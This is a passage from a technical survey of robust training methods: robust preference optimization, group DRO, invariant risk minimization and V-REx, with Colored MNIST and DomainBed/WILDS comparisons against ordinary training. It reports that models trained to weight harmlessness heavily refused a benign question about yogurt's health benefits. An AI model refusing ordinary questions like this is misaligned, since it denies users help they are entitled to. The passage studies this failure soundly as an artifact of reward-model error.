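DRO-REBEL instead centers the ball on a fresh batch of data from each training round. The current policy writes two completions per prompt, and a reward model scores them. Training then minimizes the squared error between the change in the log odds between the two completions and the difference in their scores. The adversary can shift the batch's distribution within a KL, Wasserstein or χ² ball.

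The ball therefore moves with the policy, while KLDPO's stays around an old dataset. This helps with completions the old data didn't cover. But the prompts still come from a fixed distribution, and the reward model must remain accurate on the new completions. The method's coverage assumption must also hold in every round, which gets harder as the policy becomes more certain and its two completions become more alike.

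Sahu and Wells trained models on HelpSteer2 prompts and tested them on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. They measured how often training had raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For Llama-3.2-1B, this happened in 72.1 percent of comparisons with DPO, 73.5 percent with WDPO and 74.1 percent with KLDPO. REBEL without an adversary reached 73.8 percent, and its robust versions reached 76.1 to 77.3 percent. The reported uncertainties are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so the gains of KLDPO and WDPO over DPO are small. The measure also doesn't evaluate any text the trained model generates.

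The results for an 8B model look similar but need checking. The win and loss rates for DPO (72.9 and 23.7) and WDPO (74.2 and 22.9) are identical to those Zhu and colleagues report for DPO and a different method, Robust DPO, in an experiment with different training data. Separate experiments are unlikely to match this closely by chance.

### Known groups

When a developer knows which group each record comes from, the set can consist of all mixtures of those groups. The worst mixture is always a single group, so group DRO minimizes the highest average loss of any group. A group that makes up 1 percent of the data can count as if it were the whole dataset, which a KL ball of radius 0.1 would never allow. But the developer needs group labels, and the set still excludes any group missing from the data.

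Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this approach can fail when large networks fit their training data perfectly. The training loss fell to zero for every group, so the adversary had no higher-loss group to emphasize, but the networks still did badly on new examples from some groups. Group DRO helped only with an unusually strong penalty on large weights or with early stopping. Accuracy on the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks. These experiments used classifiers, but a preference-trained model could fail in the same way after many passes over a small dataset.

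*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies the idea to DPO, with a separate loss for each group of judges. Suppose students make up 99 percent of the judges and prefer the polite email 88 percent of the time, while professors make up 1 percent and prefer it 30 percent of the time. DPO produces a policy that nearly matches the students' preferences, with a loss of 0.37 for students and 1.49 for professors. Group DRO gives both groups a loss of 0.69 by leaving the reference policy unchanged. It leaves the policy unchanged whenever the majorities of two groups disagree and the prompt doesn't reveal whose preferences apply, no matter how small one of the groups is.

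### Letting the prompt state the preference

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, avoid this deadlock by putting the desired trade-off into the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." One model can then serve people with different preferences. The developer still has to decide which trade-offs to train on, and a fixed choice may neglect the difficult ones.

Lee and colleagues prove that maximizing the average score can select a policy with a poorer worst case. Suppose 95 percent of training prompts state an easy trade-off and 5 percent a hard one. Policy A scores 4 on the easy prompts and 0 on the hard ones, while policy B scores 3 and 1. A has the higher average, 3.8 to 2.9, but B has the better worst case. In their general version, where A gains as much on the easy prompts as it loses on the hard ones, A has the higher average whenever the hard prompts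 are less than half of the total. The problem depends on limited capacity or limited training, because a model flexible enough to score 4 and 1 would match the better policy on both kinds of prompt.

Their method, MAESTRO, has an adversary that keeps shifting the distribution of trade-offs toward those the current model handles worst. With Llama-2-7B, they measured each method's score on the trade-off it handled worst. MAESTRO scored 0.76 for harmlessness against helpfulness on the BeaverTails dataset, where the best competitor scored 0.41, and 1.08 for humor against helpfulness, where the best competitor scored 0.67. It did worse on summaries, where the goals were brevity and faithfulness to the source, scoring −0.28 to the best competitor's −0.18. Lee and colleagues explain that these two goals barely conflict, so there are few badly handled trade-offs for the adversary to find.

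The competing methods differ from MAESTRO in more than the adversary, so a cleaner test replaced the adversary with three fixed distributions of trade-offs. The best of the three for harmlessness against helpfulness was the worst for humor against helpfulness. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs, with a modest advantage on the first pair and a much larger one on the second.

Another test used a change that the adversary's set didn't include. A model trained on one pair of goals received prompts that stated the other pair, and its answers covered four to five times the range they had covered before this training. This is encouraging for transfer, but both pairs include helpfulness. The test also didn't include a model trained with a fixed distribution, so the adversary may have contributed nothing to the result.

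The adversary varies only the weights on the reward models, and an error in a reward model affects every policy trained on it. When Lee and colleagues weighted harmlessness heavily in training on HH-RLHF, the models refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored such refusals highly, but a second reward model not used in training penalized them.

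## Invariant risk minimization and the conditions under which it works

Group DRO prepares a model for any mixture of the groups in the training data. The model therefore keeps using a cue that helps in every group, even if that cue would mislead it elsewhere. Invariance methods try to remove such cues by using differences between the groups. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most cows in its training pictures stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the classifier can do well on those pictures by relying on the ground, but it then fails on a cow at the beach.

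Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and cows stand on grass in 80 percent of the cow pictures from one and 90 percent of those from the other. The difference suggests that the link between cows and grass depends on where photographers happened to find cows. A cow's shape is the same in both countries. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps cues like shape, whose relation to the label is stable across environments (here, the countries), and drops cues like the ground. Ordinary training (ERM) pools the pictures and ignores which country each one came from.

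### The exact condition and two practical penalties

IRM splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. The representation is invariant if a single w is the best possible classifier on top of it in every environment. For the usual losses, this means that inputs with the same features must have the same average label in every environment where those features occur. Among the invariant representations, IRM looks for the one that predicts best:

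minimize over Φ and w the sum over e of R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best classifier on Φ in every environment e.

R_e is the average loss in environment e, and w∘Φ is the whole predictor. The objective includes the sum of the losses because a representation that discards all information can also be invariant.

*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that, if the environments vary enough, a set of variables is invariant exactly when it includes all of the label's direct causes and none of its effects. Several sets can qualify, and the smallest contains only the direct causes.

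The exact problem is hard to solve because every candidate Φ raises a new question about the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1:

minimize over Φ the sum over e of [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

Φ is now the whole predictor and outputs a single number, and w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The derivative measures how quickly the loss in environment e changes as all outputs are scaled up or down together. If it is zero, a small overall change in confidence would not reduce the loss in that environment. The weight λ controls how strongly a nonzero derivative is penalized, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

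Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a simpler penalty, V-REx:

minimize over θ the sum over e of R_e(θ) + β · Var(R_1(θ), …, R_m(θ)).

θ is the model's parameters, m is the number of environments, and Var is the variance of their average losses. Here β is the weight on that variance and has nothing to do with the KL penalty in preference training. A predictor that relies on an unstable cue usually has a lower loss where the cue is more reliable, so making the losses equal discourages it. This can mean deliberately doing worse in the easiest environment.

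### Colored MNIST

The standard test of these methods uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave digits 0 to 4 one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped 25 percent of the labels at random. They colored each image red or green according to its final label, but deliberately mismatched some of the colors, in a proportion that varied by environment. The table shows how often each cue agrees with the final label.

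| Cue | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Color | 80% | 90% | 10% |

In the pooled training data, color agrees with the label 85 percent of the time. When color and shape point to different labels, color is right about 65 percent of the time, so a model that minimizes average error follows color. The ERM network was 87.4 percent accurate in training and 17.1 percent accurate in the test environment. Group DRO also follows color, because color predicts the label better than shape does even in the worse of the two training environments. Krueger and colleagues report a test accuracy of 22.3 percent for Group DRO.

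Because of the label noise, a predictor that uses only shape can be right at most 75 percent of the time. IRMv1 scored 70.8 percent in training and 66.9 percent in the test environment. Also in the test environment, V-REx scored 68.7 percent, and an ERM network that received only grayscale images scored 73.0 percent.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, study a version simple enough to work out by hand. Shape, color and label are each +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error. One predictor outputs 0.7 times the color, and another outputs 0.5 times the shape.

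| | 0.7 × color | 0.5 × shape |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in environment 1 | 0.325 | 0.375 |
| Loss in environment 2 | 0.185 | 0.375 |
| Total loss | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| IRMv1 penalty for λ = 1 | 0.0098 | 0 |
| Variance of the losses | 0.0049 | 0 |

The best multiplier for color is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so using 0.7 makes predictions overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second. The best multiplier for shape is 0.5 in both. ERM selects the color predictor because its total loss is lower. IRMv1 selects the shape predictor once λ exceeds about 24.5, and V-REx does so once β exceeds about 49. In the image experiments, λ was between 100 and a million after a short initial phase.

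### How many environments are enough

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models. In their setup, the label is a linear function of some hidden stable features, plus noise. Other hidden features may be correlated with both the stable ones and the noise, in ways that vary between environments. The model receives d numbers that mix all these features, and its representation keeps r independent combinations of those numbers.

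The theorem says that if one classifier is optimal on this representation in more than

d − r + d/r

training environments, it is optimal in every environment with the same underlying relation between stable features and label. With ten inputs and r = 5, that takes eight environments. With 768 inputs and r = 384, it takes 387. The environments must also be in "linear general position", which roughly means that each one adds a constraint the others don't already imply. Each constraint removes one degree of freedom from the possible solutions, until only those that ignore the unstable features are left.

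Krueger and colleagues prove a similar result for predictors that have the same loss in every environment. In a linear model with equally noisy labels, such a predictor must use the true causes of the label if the environments include three different settings of each input variable. For any other predictor, equal losses would require the settings of some variable to solve a quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions.

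Two environments were enough for Colored MNIST, probably because they differ in only one cue. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, found the same with text. They used a small, frozen language model to turn each text into 768 numbers and trained a linear classifier on these. Each experiment had two training environments that differed in how closely one misleading cue followed the label. When that cue indicated the wrong label at test time, IRMv1 beat ERM in all nine setups, by 7 to 58 percentage points. On texts like those in training, IRMv1 was 2 to 12 points worse.

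### Unstable cues can add up to a stable one

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) model each feature as varying around an average that depends on the label. This average is the same in every environment for stable features but changes between environments for unstable ones. They show that, with linear models and unlimited data, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only stable features only if there are more environments than unstable features.

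Suppose pictures of cows and pictures of camels differ in two scores, one for the amount of grass and one for the number of fences. Each score has a variance of 1, and its average for camels is the negative of its average for cows. The best weight for a score is how much the log odds of "cow" should rise per point.

| | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average grass score for cows | 2 | 1 |
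| Average fence score for cows | 1 | 2 |
| Best weight on grass alone | 4 | 2 |
| Best weight on fences alone | 2 | 4 |
| Best weight on grass plus fences | 3 | 3 |

IRM would reject either cue alone, but their sum passes the test. Suppose the animal's shape has an average score of 1 and the same variance as each cue. Shape alone is then right 84 percent of the time, and the sum alone 98 percent. IRM uses both and is right 99 percent of the time in the two countries. In a third country, where grass and fences are associated with camels just as strongly, the same predictor is right only 7 percent of the time.

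Training data from the third country would show that the sum is misleading, because its best weight there is −3. In general, each environment adds one equation that a misleading combination must satisfy, and each unstable feature adds one weight to adjust. Such a combination exists if there are at least as many weights as equations, unless the environments' averages happen to be linearly dependent. Real images and texts probably have far more incidental cues than a developer has environments.

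### Invariant only near the training data

More environments don't solve the problem for nonlinear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features near the training data and all features elsewhere. When there are many unstable features, nearly all data from an environment fall inside a ball around that environment's average. With 1,000 unstable features and a suitable radius, fewer than 3 examples in 100 trillion fall outside. The predictor breaks the invariance condition only on those examples, so the IRMv1 penalty is almost zero.

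If a new environment is far enough from all the training environments, nearly all of its data fall outside the balls, where the predictor behaves like one trained with ERM. If the unstable cues also reverse strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on about 97 percent of inputs.

The theorem shows that the penalty can't rule out this predictor, but it doesn't show that a network trained with IRM would learn it. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the construction needs training environments that barely overlap. In Colored MNIST, red and green versions of every digit occur in all three environments, so there is no separate region where the predictor could switch to using color.

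A milder form of the problem occurs in practice. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) tested how well a classifier could use a network's internal features to tell the environments apart. On Colored MNIST, most of the methods they tried made the training environments hard to distinguish, but this invariance didn't carry over to the unseen environment. IRM requires a different kind of invariance, though both kinds depend in the same way on what happens outside the training data.

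### When the practical penalty accepts the wrong predictor

Another weakness of IRMv1 is that it only checks whether scaling all outputs together would help, while the exact condition also covers changing some outputs and not others. Kamath and colleagues found a case where this difference matters, using the small version of Colored MNIST with less label noise. Shape agrees with the label 90 percent of the time, while color agrees 80 percent of the time in one training environment and 75 percent in the other.

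Let the predictor be w₁ · shape + w₂ · color. Write a for the average of shape times label, here 0.8, and b for the average of color times label, which is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. The IRMv1 penalty is zero if, in each environment,

w₁² + w₂² + 2·w₁·w₂·a·b = w₁·a + w₂·b.

For this to hold at two different values of b, the terms with b must cancel, so 2·w₁·w₂·a = w₂. One possibility is w₂ = 0, which gives the shape predictor that IRM should find. The other is w₁ = 1/(2a) = 0.625, and the remaining terms then give w₂ = ±0.33. These two predictors use color and still have a penalty of zero.

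In the first environment, when shape and color both indicate +1, the average label is 0.946 and the predictor outputs 0.956. When shape indicates +1 and color indicates −1, the average label is 0.385 and the predictor outputs 0.294. The first output is too high and the second is too low, and the two errors cancel in the derivative. A classifier that could adjust the two outputs separately would correct both.

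The next table gives the losses of the three solutions. In the test environment, color agrees with the label 10 percent of the time.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical method selects the wrong predictor because that predictor has a lower training loss than the shape predictor, and the method does worse than ERM on the test. Adding more environments where color agrees with the label at least 72 percent of the time doesn't change which predictor it selects.

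The extra solutions exist only if a² is greater than one half, which for a useful shape cue means label noise below about 14.6 percent. The original Colored MNIST has 25 percent label noise, so we can infer little about cleaner data from IRMv1's success on it. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on the cleaner version, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM.

Exact IRM can also select a poor predictor when several are invariant. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, one invariant predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. IRM instead selects a second, which has a lower loss in the training environments but a loss approaching 0.50 in others, no better than always outputting zero.

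### Choosing the penalty's weight

With finite data, small sampling errors make even a stable cue look slightly unstable. Kamath and colleagues imitate this by changing how often shape agrees with the label in three environments, from 75 percent in each to 75.5, 74.5 and 74.9 percent. If the penalty must be exactly zero, the only remaining solution outputs zero for every image. IRMv1 still works at moderate values of λ but abruptly switches to this useless solution when λ gets too large.

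The developer therefore needs a λ large enough to remove color but small enough to keep shape, and it is hard to choose one using the training environments. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* that held-out data from those environments contain the same misleading correlation, so validation favors models that use it. Arjovsky and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing IRM's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment. Their test accuracy of 66.9 percent shows that IRMv1 can find a good predictor, but a developer facing an unknown task couldn't have chosen the settings that way.

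### What preference data would have to provide

When the labels are judges' verdicts, the environments could be different panels of judges, products or languages, but someone has to record which environment each comparison came from. Splitting a pooled dataset at random doesn't help, because both halves have the same distribution. Splitting it by an arbitrary variable can create new misleading correlations and destroy the stable one. Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, faced a similar problem with reasoning data and built groups of problems with the same logical structure.

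The environments also have to differ in how well misleading cues predict the preferred answer. If the longer answer wins 80 percent of comparisons in every environment, IRM does not penalize the model for relying on length. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that any misleading feature looks invariant when the environments don't vary it. Grunenwald and colleagues report that earlier studies of language tasks found clearer benefits when researchers built the environments around a known bias than when they used existing sources. The developer may therefore need to suspect a cue before IRM can remove it.

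IRM also needs a stable standard of judgment, but it adds nothing if that standard is stable in every respect. If judges have the same preference probabilities in every environment, the environments differ only by covariate shift, and ordinary training of a well-specified model already finds the right solution. Krueger and colleagues likewise expect no gain from IRM in that case. Colored MNIST is different because the researchers colored the images after flipping the labels, so color carries information about the label that shape doesn't. In preference data, the answers exist before the verdict, so the verdict can't affect their length.

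IRM could help if panels share the standard that matters and differ in other tastes. Suppose two panels both choose the more accurate answer 75 percent of the time, but one prefers long answers more strongly. IRM could then keep accuracy and drop length. But if one panel is more careful and chooses the more accurate answer 90 percent of the time, accuracy is no longer invariant either, and the exact method might have to give even odds for every pair. IRM can tolerate extra noise in a numerical label if the average stays the same, but extra noise in a yes-or-no verdict changes the average. V-REx has trouble with both kinds of noise, because noisier environments have higher losses even under the right predictor.

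Even a standard that is the same in every training environment may change in the next one. Kamath and colleagues construct a case in which shape is equally reliable across infinitely many training environments but less reliable in later ones. They can rule this out by assuming that all probabilities change so smoothly across environments that their values in one region determine their values everywhere else. There is little reason to expect a new group of judges to satisfy that assumption.

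Lopez-Paz, who helped develop IRM, still defends its underlying idea. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) argues that we should judge a statement's truth by whether it holds up across relevant changes of environment, not by how probable it is under one distribution. For aligned behavior, the developer has to decide which changes are relevant. Translating a question about drug doses into French shouldn't affect whether the model answers it, but learning that the person asking is a child perhaps should.

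## Invariance methods tested against ordinary training

IRM beat ordinary training (ERM) on Colored MNIST, but the data contained a planted cue and the settings were chosen partly by test results. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) examined whether IRM and similar methods still help under more realistic conditions, and found that they mostly don't. Both had helped develop IRM, which makes this finding more credible.

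### The DomainBed comparison

Their testbed, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each with three to six environments. PACS, for instance, has the same kinds of objects in photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The researchers train on all but one environment, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each environment.

Earlier papers used different networks and tuning, and some didn't explain how they chose their settings, so it was hard to tell which methods were better. In DomainBed, all methods use the same network on a given dataset and get 20 random choices of settings for each hidden environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight alternatives, including IRM and group DRO. They ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

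ERM performed much better than its reputation suggested. With a large network, varied training images and careful tuning, it averaged 85.7 percent accuracy on PACS, above the best published result for any method, 84.5 percent. The older methods might also improve with the same setup, so the comparison on equal terms matters more. The outcome of that comparison depends partly on how the researchers pick one model out of the 20.

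### Choosing a model for an unseen environment

Developers normally choose training settings, such as the learning rate or the weight of a penalty, by trying several values and keeping whichever does best on held-out data that resembles what the model will encounter. They have no such data when the test environment is unseen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore treat the rule for choosing these settings as part of the method, and call a method without such a rule incomplete.

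They tried three rules for choosing a model. In the first, they set aside part of the data from each training environment and picked the model with the highest accuracy on that held-out data, which makes sense if the new environment is similar to the old ones. In the second, they left out one training environment at a time, tested on it, and then retrained on all of them with the settings that did best on average. This assumes that the environments, including the new one, come from a common population. In the third, called the oracle, they picked the model by its accuracy in the test environment. A developer can't do this for an unknown task, but it shows whether any of the 20 settings would have worked.

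The table gives average accuracy over all seven datasets for ERM and five of the alternatives. CORAL and MMD push the network's internal features toward the same distribution in every environment, and Mixup trains on blends of examples from different environments.

| Method | Held-out data from training environments | Leave one environment out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
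| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

None of the eight alternatives beat ERM by more than one point under any rule. With held-out training data, IRM trailed ERM by a point, mostly because of DomainNet, the hardest dataset, where it scored 35.7 percent to ERM's 41.2. IRM was ahead by 0.7 points on two other datasets.

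The selection rule matters most on Colored MNIST. With held-out training data, ERM scored 52.0 percent and IRM 51.8. With the oracle, ERM scored 58.5 and IRM 70.2, which is close to the 75 percent that a perfect shape predictor would get. So the 20 settings included a good one for IRM, but validation on the training environments selected models that use color instead.

Leaving out an environment for validation doesn't solve this. Colored MNIST has three environments, so with one hidden for the test and another left out for validation, each trial model learns from only one, and IRM has no other environment to compare it with. Under this rule, IRM scored 36.3 percent and ERM scored 34.2 percent.

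IRM's small lead over ERM in the oracle column comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM trails ERM by an average of 1.8 points, even with the help of test data.

### Natural shifts and newer comparisons

*WILDS* (2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. One has photos of 182 animal species from more than 200 camera traps, and the test photos come from traps that aren't in the training data. Another has tissue samples from five hospitals, and in others the test data are product reviews by new customers or code from new repositories. CORAL, IRM and group DRO generally did no better than ERM on these datasets, except on CivilComments, where a classifier has to recognize toxic comments about different groups of people.

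The results from 2026 are more varied, but they don't support IRM or V-REx. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, trained models to recognize activities such as walking or climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. They tested the models on datasets from other people and phones, and separately with the phone in new positions on the body. They did 410,400 runs, combining 13 training objectives with different networks, kinds of pretraining and changes to the architecture. When they changed only the objective, none of the other 12 was significantly better than ERM in either test, and several were significantly worse on new datasets.

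V-REx beat ERM in only 33.6 percent of runs and was 4.6 points less accurate on average. These figures include runs with badly chosen settings, so they partly measure how sensitive V-REx is to tuning. On new phone positions, V-REx beat ERM about half the time. The best result on new positions, 4.9 points above plain ERM, came from combining pretraining and an architecture that adapts its filters to each input with ERM++, a version of ERM with a better training routine. V-REx with the same pretraining and architecture came second, 4.2 points above plain ERM, so the V-REx penalty was probably not the reason for the gain.

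Napoli and Borin also measured how much accuracy is lost to the selection rule. They saved each model 100 times during training and kept the version that was most accurate in the training environments. With this rule, the best configurations that changed objective, pretraining and architecture together beat plain ERM by an average of 2.0 points on new phone positions. Picking the version that did best on the test data would have raised the gain to 7.6 points. On new datasets, the gains were 2.3 and 4.3 points. Some of the difference between the two rules is luck, because the second picks the best of 100 versions on the test data itself, but on new positions the difference is larger than almost any difference between objectives.

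Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, compared ERM with eight methods designed for models that combine several kinds of data, such as video and sound. Most of their models started from pretrained networks. They call the gains over ERM marginal, but their results look better than that. For training on several environments, they report ten average accuracies across action recognition, motor faults and sentiment. MOOSA, which adds self-supervised exercises that connect the kinds of data, beat ERM in all ten, by 1.0 to 8.3 points. JAT, which trains the network to produce features that don't reveal the environment, did too, by 0.5 to 4.1 points.

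So an invariance method can have at least a small, consistent advantage. It is harder to know in advance which method to use. MBCD had the best average on kitchen videos with sound and the worst on motor faults, where it fell below ERM. Every method was far from solving the problem. On motor faults, MOOSA reached 78 percent, while a model trained on data from the test environment reached almost 100.

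Neither comparison shows what IRM or V-REx would add to a large pretrained model, because Napoli and Borin didn't test large pretrained models and Dong and colleagues didn't test either penalty.

### When pretraining already covers the test

Pretraining has left little to improve on some of the old benchmarks. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports results with CLIP, a family of models trained on images and captions from the web. A simple linear classifier, trained with ERM on features from a medium-sized CLIP model, averages 96.7 percent on PACS, 11 points more than ERM scored in DomainBed with an older network. Giving the classifier information about the environment as well, such as the description "a pencil sketch", brought the average to 96.8 percent. This is roughly the opposite of an invariance method, because it lets the classifier treat each environment differently,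 and it made almost no difference either.

However, sketches and cartoons are common on the web, so they probably weren't new to CLIP. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, warn that web-scale datasets cover so many kinds of images that they may include the test environments. The problem predates CLIP, and *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends replacing the usual supervised pretraining with self-supervised pretraining or training from scratch, and testing on more than one hidden environment. CLIP's score on PACS is good evidence that broad pretraining helps with environments it has covered, but much weaker evidence about environments it missed.

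### Penalties that raise the training loss

In *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, Sener and Koltun (2023) offer an explanation for why invariance penalties often fail to help. The loss in a new environment equals the loss in the training environments plus the gap between the two. A penalty is meant to shrink the gap, but it can also raise the training loss. If the training loss rises by more than the gap shrinks, the model does worse in both the training environments and the new one.

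The WILDS results fit this explanation. CORAL had a smaller gap than ERM on seven of nine problems, but ERM did better in the new environments on seven of nine. In code completion, for example, ERM's accuracy fell from 75.4 percent on familiar repositories to 67.9 percent on new ones. CORAL's accuracy fell less, from 70.6 to 65.9 percent, but it was still lower than ERM's on new repositories because it had started lower.

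Sener and Koltun therefore reduce the penalty only as far as the training loss allows. At step t, their method looks for the update that most reduces the penalty within a limited distance of the update ERM would make. This limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. The method raised V-REx's DomainBed average from 65.6 to 67.7 percent, compared with 66.6 for ERM. It also improved CORAL on all seven WILDS datasets they tried. They say the improved CORAL beats ERM on six of the seven, but in their table ERM is ahead on two, one by only 0.1 points.

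The method assumes that a single predictor can do as well as possible in both the training and the new environments. Sener and Koltun acknowledge that this assumption fails when the training data contain a strong misleading cue, because ignoring the cue must then raise the training loss. On Colored MNIST, their method raised V-REx's score only from 51.8 to 52.7 percent. A higher training loss can thus mean that the penalty is removing either a misleading cue or something useful, and it's impossible to tell which from the training data.

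Galstyan and colleagues found another reason why invariant features may not help, which is that the classifier on top of them can fail in a new environment even when the features are good enough. They conclude that invariant features are neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance there.

### What theory says about beating ERM

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, analyze ERM under the assumption that all environments are random draws from one population. With n training environments, m examples in each, and losses between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

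average loss in unseen environments ≤ training loss + 2R_mn + 2R_n + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2mn)) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The R terms measure how well the model class can fit random noise, given mn examples or n environments. Adding more examples per environment does not reduce the last term. With three training environments, as in PACS, and 95 percent confidence, that term alone is 2.6, so the bound is useless. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 2,000 environments.

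The same analysis gives an upper limit on how far ERM falls short of the best model in the class. For typical classes, this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√(mn) + 1/√n. Li and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a better method should either prove a smaller shortfall or make specific assumptions about how the data arise, as causal methods do. This demand is reasonable, but an upper limit on ERM's shortfall doesn't prove that ERM is the best method.

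Li and colleagues also recommend simpler or more strongly regularized models for new environments, because a flexible model can overfit to its training environments as well as to its training examples. They would choose the amount of regularization by leaving out whole environments, since held-out data from familiar environments overestimate performance on new ones. ERM's average on DomainBed was 3.2 points lower under that rule, which seems to conflict with their advice, but 2.5 of those points come from Colored MNIST, where the rule left only one environment to train on.

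Rosenfeld and colleagues, who had earlier criticized IRM, studied ERM as a game in which an adversary repeatedly presents the learner with a new environment. In interpolation, the new environment mixes known environments in new proportions. Extrapolation also allows negative proportions, which exaggerate the differences between environments. For instance, eight parts of the 80 percent environment minus seven parts of the 90 percent one gives the 10 percent color agreement of Colored MNIST's test environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that ERM, or a version of it with added noise, is as good as any method in the worst case, for both interpolation and extrapolation.

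This is a stronger defense of ERM than an upper limit on its shortfall, but it applies to a narrower situation. As Li and colleagues point out, each environment has unlimited data, and the adversary must build new environments from a fixed set. The learner also updates its model after each round, and the guarantee applies to the whole series of rounds. A model that a developer trains once and releases may do badly in the first environment that differs from the training data.

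### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shift

Defenders of invariance methods object that most of these tests don't measure whether a model relies on misleading cues. Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on the new data too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If the benchmarks contained a misleading cue that reversed in the test, the models that relied on it most in training should do worst. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions under which a shift in the data exposes a model's reliance on such a cue, and proves that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets audited in the paper still had the pattern.

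Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. The model had learned to look for the chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. It would look robust on X-rays taken after treatment at another hospital, but it would fail on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves noted that in all their datasets except Colored MNIST, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not which label belongs to an image. This is covariate shift, where a well-specified model gains nothing from IRM. *OoD Bench* (2022) explicitly separated "diversity shift", such as a new drawing style, from "correlation shift", where the link between a cue and the label changes. Six of the seven datasets have little correlation shift, so averaging over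 all seven hides most of what happens on Colored MNIST.

Averages can also hide a problem within a single dataset. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse, the reverse of the usual pattern. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. Finding some such examples isn't surprising, since the researchers searched for them. But the groups' size and the recognizable features their members share suggest real misleading cues.

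For language models, too, results on one test set poorly predict results on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compares results on several shifted test sets after removing the effect of accuracy on familiar data. It finds that the adjusted results on two test sets are sometimes positively and sometimes negatively correlated, and the sign can differ between models. A good score on one new task therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped using misleading cues in general.

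The objection to the benchmarks convincingly explains why IRM gains nothing on PACS, but the evidence on whether IRM would win on better benchmarks is not encouraging. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that methods that use groups or environments should do well when the misleading cue is simple and changes a lot, as in Colored MNIST. In the paper's own version of that dataset, IRM beat ERM by 72 percent to 69 with 500 training images, but only by 91 to 90 with 2,000.

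CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, is a more natural test. The usual task is to recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people in the photos are men, so a classifier can use gender as a cue. Methods are judged by their accuracy on the worst group, such as blond men. In *Change is Hard* (2023), IRM scored 63.0 percent, ERM 62.6 percent, and Group DRO 89.0 percent.

### Known groups in new proportions

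Group DRO's success on CelebA is typical of problems where the test contains the same groups as the training data. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) gives the accuracies below for the worst group, in percent. In Waterbirds, a photo's background is a misleading cue to the kind of bird, and in MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Reweighting gives examples from rare groups more weight.

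| Dataset | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
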